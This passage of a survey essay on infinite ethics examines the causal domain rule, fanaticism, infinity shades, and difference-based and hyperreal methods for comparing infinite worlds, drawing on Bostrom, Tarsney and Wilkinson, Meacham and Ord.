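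The time available for life and computation is also limited. Long before heat death is complete, protons are expected to decay and black holes to evaporate, leaving isolated particles that can't support either. Accelerating expansion also rules out an old proposal for surviving indefinitely, which was to hibernate for longer and longer periods as the universe cooled, doing unlimited thinking on a limited supply of energy. The expansion produces a faint radiation that stops the temperature from falling towards zero.

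Finally, a finite region can store only a finite amount of information. One standard bound for the reachable universe is about 8 × 10<sup>121</sup> bits. This counts against infinite computation, at least as a way to simulate infinitely many different minds. Sandberg and Manheim also use finiteness to respond to the view that some things are infinitely valuable in themselves. For example, someone may hold that no number of bananas is worth a human life. The Milky Way has enough mass for only about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> bananas, so valuing a life at one more banana than that gives the same verdict as valuing it infinitely in every choice the person could face there.

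They treat Boltzmann brains less consistently. At one point they say that we cannot affect these minds or their distribution, but elsewhere they allow that our acts may affect them in fundamentally unpredictable ways. Only the first claim would make Boltzmann brains irrelevant under the causal domain rule as it stands.

Bostrom objects that the physics might be wrong. Sandberg and Manheim accept that they cannot refute this, since many successful theories of the past turned out to be false. But they give two reasons to think future discoveries won't remove the limits. First, science usually builds on earlier results instead of discarding them, as when Einstein explained gravity further without abolishing it. Second, new theories have tended to tighten the bounds on what is possible. Relativity allows fewer kinds of motion than Newton's mechanics did, and quantum mechanics restricts what anyone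 can know or control on small scales. For a civilization to grow endlessly, several independent findings would also have to be mistaken, including those about the expansion of the universe and the decay of matter.

These are good reasons to think an infinite reach improbable. But Sandberg and Manheim still give it a very small probability above zero, which is enough for Bostrom's argument. They concede in their conclusion that any chance that they are wrong makes the expected value infinite, much as in Pascal's wager. That chance may not be especially small, since one in a thousand doesn't seem too high a probability that physicists have misunderstood something about the ultimate fate of the universe. Their argument also covers only a single universe, so it doesn't address the possibility of creating new ones.

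Sandberg and Manheim also question whether an agent must weigh these possibilities by their expected value. A person might prefer a certain $100 to a 60 per cent chance of $200, which is worth $120 on average. The gamble becomes more attractive if similar choices will come up often, since the wins and losses should even out. But the question of which laws of physics hold is settled only once, so that reason for following the average doesn't apply. This is a fair criticism of multiplying infinity by a tiny probability. But the causal domain rule doesn't by itself replace that method, so anyone who uses the criticism to defend the domain rule is also changing the selection rule.

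### Influence through distant copies

All these scenarios involve causal influence. But infinite value can be at stake even if our causal reach is certainly finite, through the infinitely many exact duplicates that each of us has in the universe Knobe and colleagues describe.

Carlsmith imagines someone deciding whether to spend $5,000 on saving a life or on a family holiday. If the universe contains infinitely many very similar people facing the same choice, choosing to donate is strong evidence that they donate too. Evidential decision theory, which counts what an act is evidence for, therefore treats the donation as saving infinitely many lives and giving up infinitely many holidays. It isn't obvious how to weigh one infinity against the other. The same problem arises for trivial acts, since even one paper cut is evidence of infinitely many.

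Carlsmith observes that the causal route to infinite influence needs stranger science, while the non-causal route needs only a stranger decision theory. Sandberg and Manheim disagree, saying that non-causal theories lead to infinite value only when combined with certain cosmologies, such as Max Tegmark's proposal that every mathematical structure is physically real. They note that a single universe could be finite even beyond the region we can reach. But many cosmologists think that ours is infinite, and ordinary spatial infinity is enough to supply the copies. Sandberg and Manheim also find it "a bit perverse" to base ethics on these theories, since their supporters usually defend them on the consequentialist ground that they lead to better results.

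The causal domain rule excludes distant copies because a choice doesn't cause what they do. The rule therefore depends on causal decision theory, which is disputed. An evidential decision theorist has no reason to accept the restriction, and someone unsure which theory is right may not be able to rely on it either. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist in this uncertain position should hedge, giving more weight to the theory on which more is at stake. They conclude that the altruist should follow evidential decision theory even if causal decision theory seems considerably more likely to be true.

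If that is right, doubt about decision theory causes the same trouble as doubt about physics. Suppose a person is 99 per cent confident in causal decision theory, on which a donation saves one life, and 1 per cent confident in evidential decision theory, on which it saves infinitely many. Weighting the two verdicts by these probabilities gives an infinite result. Tarsney and Wilkinson say only that this might follow if we treat uncertainty about decision theory like uncertainty about the facts. A defender of the causal rule could deny that we should, and hold that the correct decision theory determines what we ought to do even if we are unsure of it.

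Even then, excluding the copies would not protect the rule from fanaticism. Bostrom makes this point about theories that can rank infinite values. For such theories, the size of a probability doesn't matter as long as it is above zero. Ignoring what our choices are evidence for therefore doesn't help if there is still some chance that they cause infinitely much.

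## Can the rule be repaired, or its verdicts reached without leaving anything out?

On its own, the causal domain rule fails because an agent always has some chance of affecting an infinite amount of value. Bostrom therefore tries to combine it with a new selection rule, the part of the theory that determines what to do once the values are known. Most later writers instead keep every location in the domain and compare worlds by the differences between them.

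### Combining the rule with a new selection rule

One candidate is the extended decision rule. For each act, let P(+) be the probability that the world will contain infinite good and at most finite bad if the agent performs it. Let P(−) be the probability of infinite bad and at most finite good. The agent should choose the act with the highest P(+) − P(−), breaking ties by expected value on the assumption that the world is finite. Canonically infinite worlds contain both infinite good and infinite bad, so they count towards neither probability. Someone who cannot influence the chance of infinite value therefore acts as though the world were finite, and the rule ranks feeding the starving above genocide.

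The drawback is fanaticism. An act that raised P(+) by 10<sup>−16</sup> would be obligatory even if it were certain to wipe out a million human species. Bostrom argues that far-fetched possibilities, such as a deity who would reward an act infinitely and another who would punish it, are unlikely to cancel out, because their probabilities would have to match exactly and depend partly on hunches and loose analogies. A more promising defence is that infinite value is most likely to come from descendants who learn to create infinitely many people, so even a fanatic would have reason to promote a decent society that survives. But that empirical assumption may be false.

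Adding the causal rule hardly helps, since agents would still have to pursue any remote chance of causing infinite value. Bostrom concludes that the rule has its usual drawback, an obligation to do good that does not improve the world, and no significant benefit.

That may be slightly too harsh. Under the extended decision rule alone, the wrongness of genocide could depend on a tiny chance that the universe is finite, which Bostrom himself finds counterintuitive. Adding the causal rule would make it depend only on the much higher chance that our effects are finite. But the combination does nothing about fanaticism, the more serious problem.

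The other candidate is infinity shades, which ignores every possibility involving infinite value, however probable. Ignoring only very improbable outcomes would not work. Bostrom points out that a canonically infinite world is more likely than a core melt at any particular nuclear reactor, so a threshold low enough to include reactor accidents would also include infinite worlds. Infinity shades prevents both paralysis and fanaticism, but it can distort ordinary decisions.

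Bostrom imagines a research council choosing between two groups of physicists. The Oxford group wants to study a theory that implies a canonically infinite world, and the Cambridge group one that implies a finite world. Funding a true theory does more good than funding a false one, and on ordinary grounds the Oxford application is slightly stronger. But a funder using infinity shades ignores every possibility in which the Oxford theory is true, and so funds Cambridge.

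The strength of the evidence makes no difference. Suppose the funder is 99 per cent sure that the Oxford theory is true and 1 per cent sure that the Cambridge theory is, and that funding the true theory is worth 10. Funding Oxford has an expected value of 9.9, and funding Cambridge has an expected value of 0.1. Infinity shades removes the 99 per cent from the calculation, so Cambridge ranks higher on the remaining 1 per cent.

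The causal rule helps here because the funder now ignores only the possibilities in which the grant has infinite effects. An infinite universe in which the grant does a finite amount of good stays in the calculation, so Oxford wins. More generally, we are less likely to cause infinite value than to live in a world that contains it, so combining the causal rule with infinity shades ignores less than using infinity shades alone.

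Some distortion remains. If a third group wanted to find out whether people could create new universes, the funder would have to ignore the possibility that made the research important. Someone who could create an endless world of misery would also have to ignore that misery.

Bostrom regards this as the only potentially useful combination for theories that give no moral weight to how value is arranged in space and time. He concludes that infinity shades alone is ad hoc and causes serious distortions. Adding the causal rule reduces the distortions, but it further compromises aggregative consequentialism and remains ad hoc. The extended decision rule alone stays closest to the spirit of aggregative consequentialism, but it makes all moral reasoning depend on far-fetched speculation and has a severe fanaticism problem. None of the three meets the strictest standard for a moral theory, and he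 leaves open how to weigh their drawbacks. If the arrangement of value matters morally, other aggregation rules become available, and he finds that the causal rule adds nothing significant to them.

### Comparing worlds by their differences

The rival approach changes how we compare worlds without changing the domain. Tarsney and Wilkinson call its basic principle Sum of Differences. For each location, we subtract its value in the second world from its value in the first, then add up the differences. If the sum is positive, the first world is better, and if it is zero, the worlds are equally good. A location that exists in only one of the worlds counts as 0 in the other. The sum may be infinite, but if it depends on the order in which we add the terms, the principle gives no verdict.

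In Bostrom's endless line of happy and unhappy people, the differences add up to 1, so the world is better if the agent helps p3. The agent ought to help because this improves the world, so the complaint about doing good without improving the world no longer applies.

A sceptic might suspect that this merely relabels the causal rule's verdict. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, gives a reason to think otherwise. He cites a proof by Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne that essentially the same principle follows from three others, provided that "at least as good as" is transitive:

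- Pareto: a world is at least as good as another if it has at least as much value at every location, and better if it also has more at some location.
- Separability: adding the same values to both worlds, location by location, does not change their ranking.
- Finite Sum: worlds with finite totals rank by those totals.

Wilkinson's example is a choice between saving one person and saving five others, in a universe where infinitely many further people are at level 1 either way. If we leave out the further people, the totals are 1 and 5, so saving the five is better by Finite Sum. By Separability, we can then add the further people back without changing the ranking.

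This also supplies a step that the causal rule lacked. We cannot subtract the combined value of everyone the agent cannot affect, because that value is undefined, but separability lets us remove these people location by location without totaling their value. An aggregative consequentialist has good reason to accept separability, since the idea that only differences in local value matter is central to the theory.

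The approach requires a decision about what the locations are. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that even a weak form of Pareto cannot hold both for people and for positions in space and time. In an endless row of seats numbered by the integers, suppose the person in seat *n* has well-being *n*. Everyone then moves up two seats, and the well-being at each seat falls by 1. Each person still gains 1. The person from seat 5, for example, is now in seat 7 at level 6. Sum of Differences favours the move if people are the locations and opposes it if seats are.

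### From worlds to risky choices

Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan defended an early version of this approach in *Infinite Value and Finitely Additive Value Theory* (1997). They also proposed using the natural order of times or places when the order of adding matters. Suppose an immortal can have daily well-being of 3, 2, 3, 2, … or 4, 0, 4, 0, …. Subtracting the second life from the first gives −1, 2, −1, 2, …, so Sum of Differences doesn't rank the two lives. But if we add the differences in order of time, the first life is ahead from the fourth day onwards.

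Bostrom objects that even a complete ranking of worlds would not resolve the paralysis, because agents are never certain what their acts will lead to. In Meacham's example, one option guarantees the second-best of three outcomes, and another gives an even chance of the best or the worst. Which to choose depends on how much better or worse the outcomes are, and a ranking does not contain that information.

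The objection is right if outcomes are only ranked, but a finite sum of differences also gives how much better one outcome is than another. If the best outcome beats the second-best by 10, and the second-best beats the worst by 1, an even gamble between the best and the worst is better than the second-best by 4.5 on average.

Tarsney and Wilkinson state a general principle for such cases, called Sum of Value-Probability Differences. For each location and each level of value, we find how much more likely that level is at that location under one option than under the other. We multiply this difference by the level of value, then add up the results. If the sum is positive whatever order we add the terms in, the first option is better. In their example, each option has two equally likely outcomes.

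| Option | Probability | l1 | l2 | l3 | l4 | l5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| P1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| P2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | … |
| P2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |

Both options have a chance of infinite value, so their ordinary expected totals tie at infinity. But from l4 onwards, every location has an even chance of 1 or 0 under either option, so the probability differences there are all zero and only the first three locations count. Their expected values add up to 3 under P1 (2 + 1 + 0) and 2 under P2 (1 + 0 + 1), so P1 is better.

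The same reasoning works whenever two options give different chances to only finitely many locations and the expected values there are finite. The agent can then calculate as if only those locations existed. The causal domain rule was meant to permit this kind of finite reasoning, but here it follows from how we compare options, so no one has to stipulate that the rest of the universe doesn't count. It also doesn't depend on one contested theory, because according to Tarsney and Wilkinson, every existing proposal for comparing risky options in infinite worlds implies their principle when combined with Sum of Differences.

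### Predictable effects as the boundary

The locations that drop out can include ones that the agent can affect. Tarsney and Wilkinson suggest a case in which a coin toss determines what happens from l4 onwards. Those locations get 1 on heads if the agent chooses P1, and 1 on tails if the agent chooses P2. The choice then partly determines whether infinitely many lives go well, yet everyone's chances are the same either way. These would have to count as infinite effects under the causal domain rule, but they make no difference under the new principle.

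The rule now counts only predictable effects, meaning changes in the probability, given the agent's evidence, of how things go at some location. This excludes the Boltzmann brains that might form after heat death, because on our evidence the probability that a particular one appears at a particular place and time is the same whatever we do. Each such location therefore contributes zero. The endless effects of raising a hand can presumably be treated the same way.

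Tarsney and Wilkinson assume causal decision theory, so they still restrict themselves to causal influence when assigning probabilities. If they used evidential probabilities instead, the problem of distant copies would return.

The other concerns chaos, the tendency of small changes to grow into large, unpredictable ones. Wilkinson's *Chaos, add infinitum* argues that if the universe is both chaotic and infinite, outcomes that differ by chaotic effects are incomparable, even under the existing proposals for comparing infinite worlds. He argues that we can overcome this, but only by accepting some "peculiar implications" about how aggregation works.

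If he is right about the incomparability, the complaint about doing good without improving the world partly applies again. Helping p3 could give the world better prospects, because p3's chances improve and nobody else's change. But once the effects had spread to infinitely many people, leaving some better off and some worse off, the resulting world might be neither better nor worse than if the agent had not helped. Someone who thinks agents should improve prospects may accept this, but there is more reason to worry if the point of acting well is to make the actual world better.

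### When the predictable effects are infinite

Some choices, such as those that change humanity's chances of long-term survival, may predictably affect infinitely many locations. Tarsney and Wilkinson doubt that choosing what to have for breakfast does.

Some of these cases are easy to rank. Suppose an act raises the probability of an infinite population from 0.50 to 0.51, and each life in that population would have value 1. Each possible person adds 0.01 × 1 to the sum, so the sum is infinite whatever order the terms are added in, and the act is better. But this verdict is fanatical, because no finite benefit from the alternative could reverse it.

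Now suppose the population would contain infinitely many people at +1 and infinitely many at −1. Raising its probability from 0.50 to 0.51 contributes +0.01 for each good life and −0.01 for each bad one. This sum depends on how we group the terms, as does the total value of a canonically infinite world. The principle therefore gives no verdict, and intuition gives no clear one either.

The difficulty arises even without bad lives. In another of their cases, a choice affects the values of a future society. One set of values would give infinitely many people 2 and infinitely many others 6, while another would give the first group 3 and the second group 4. If the choice makes the less equal society more likely by 0.01, each member of the first group loses 0.01 in expectation and each member of the second gains 0.02. Because there are infinitely many losses and infinitely many gains, the sum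 again depends on the order in which they are added.

The causal domain rule would not help in these cases, since the agent can affect all these people. Still, the method of differences leads to paralysis only when an agent's options change the chances of infinitely many locations and those changes have no settled sum. Tarsney and Wilkinson think our more consequential choices may plausibly be like this, and they consider widespread incomparability among real choices a good reason to reject the theory that implies it.

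### Stronger methods

Meacham applies the method directly to acts in a proposal he calls direct difference taking. He works out the expected value at each location under each act, then adds up the differences between acts across locations. An act is impermissible if some alternative beats it in every order of adding, and otherwise it is permissible. When the order determines which of two acts comes out ahead, the agent may therefore do either. In the case of the mixed population, the agent would be permitted to raise its probability or not.

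Direct difference taking can be too permissive. Suppose babies are equally spaced along a line, one for every integer. One option gives the positive-numbered babies 9 and the rest 0, and the other gives every baby 1. Direct difference taking permits both options, even if the 9 becomes 1.1. Arntzenius's method compares the options within a finite region and then expands the region. It favours the unequal option at 9 and the equal option at 1.1, which seems more sensible. But it does so by giving moral weight to where the babies are, and Meacham denies that any ordering of them is morally privileged.

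Wilkinson objects to taking expected values location by location, which Arntzenius, Bostrom and Meacham all do in some form. His example is a new energy source that would bring large but temporary benefits at some unknown future date, and pollution that would harm people forever. To illustrate with simple numbers, suppose exactly one future generation will benefit. Generation *n* has probability 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> of being the one that does, in which case it gains 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> and every other generation loses 1. Each generation's expected benefit is then 2 and its expected loss is less than 1, so its net expected value is positive. Yet whichever generation benefits, the total gain is finite and the total loss is infinite.

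Location-by-location expectations favour using the energy source, although it is certain to make the world infinitely worse. Wilkinson prefers to find the difference between the worlds in each possible case first and take the expectation afterwards, which gives the opposite verdict. Tarsney and Wilkinson's principle is silent here because the order of adding matters. (Meacham's proposal avoids this version of the case, because he assumes that there are only finitely many possible states of the world.)

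Ord goes further and assigns actual totals to infinite worlds. He uses the hyperreal numbers, which include many infinite numbers and in which adding 1 always gives a larger number. An endless row of people, each at 1, has running totals of 1, 2, 3, and so on, and this sequence represents an infinite number that he calls ω. Raising one person from 1 to 2 raises the total to ω + 1.

These totals can be multiplied by probabilities, which answers Bostrom's complaint about bare rankings. In one of Bostrom's own examples, one act guarantees a world worth ω + 2, and another gives a world worth ω with probability *p* and one worth ω + 3 otherwise. The gamble is worth ω + 3 − 3*p*, so it is better if *p* is below 1/3. (Ord suggested the approach to Bostrom in 2004, and Bostrom's paper discusses it.)

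The method gives the helping act a higher total in Bostrom's line of people. If we start at p3 and add the next neighbour on each side at every step, the running totals are 1, −1, 1, −1, … when the agent does nothing and 2, 0, 2, 0, … when the agent helps. Whether the first sequence equals 1 or −1 depends on an ultrafilter, which is an arbitrary choice of which infinite sets of steps count as large. But the total for helping is exactly 1 higher whichever ultrafilter we choose.

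The hyperreal approach needs a starting point from which to add, but Ord notes that physical space is widely thought not to have a privileged one. He also doesn't see how to apply the approach to an infinite set of people with no arrangement in space. It remains fanatical too, and he suspects that the remedy is to limit how much we can be morally required to do, rather than to change how we value infinite options.

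Any method of this kind seems bound to leave some worlds unranked or to rank some arbitrarily. Suppose a ranking satisfies Pareto, and swapping values among finitely many locations never makes a world better or worse. Mathematicians and economists have proved that such a ranking must either leave some pairs of worlds unranked or have no explicit description. Tarsney and Wilkinson think that a ranking nobody could describe would be arbitrary, because it would rest on infinitely many separate facts about which world is better, with nothing to explain them.
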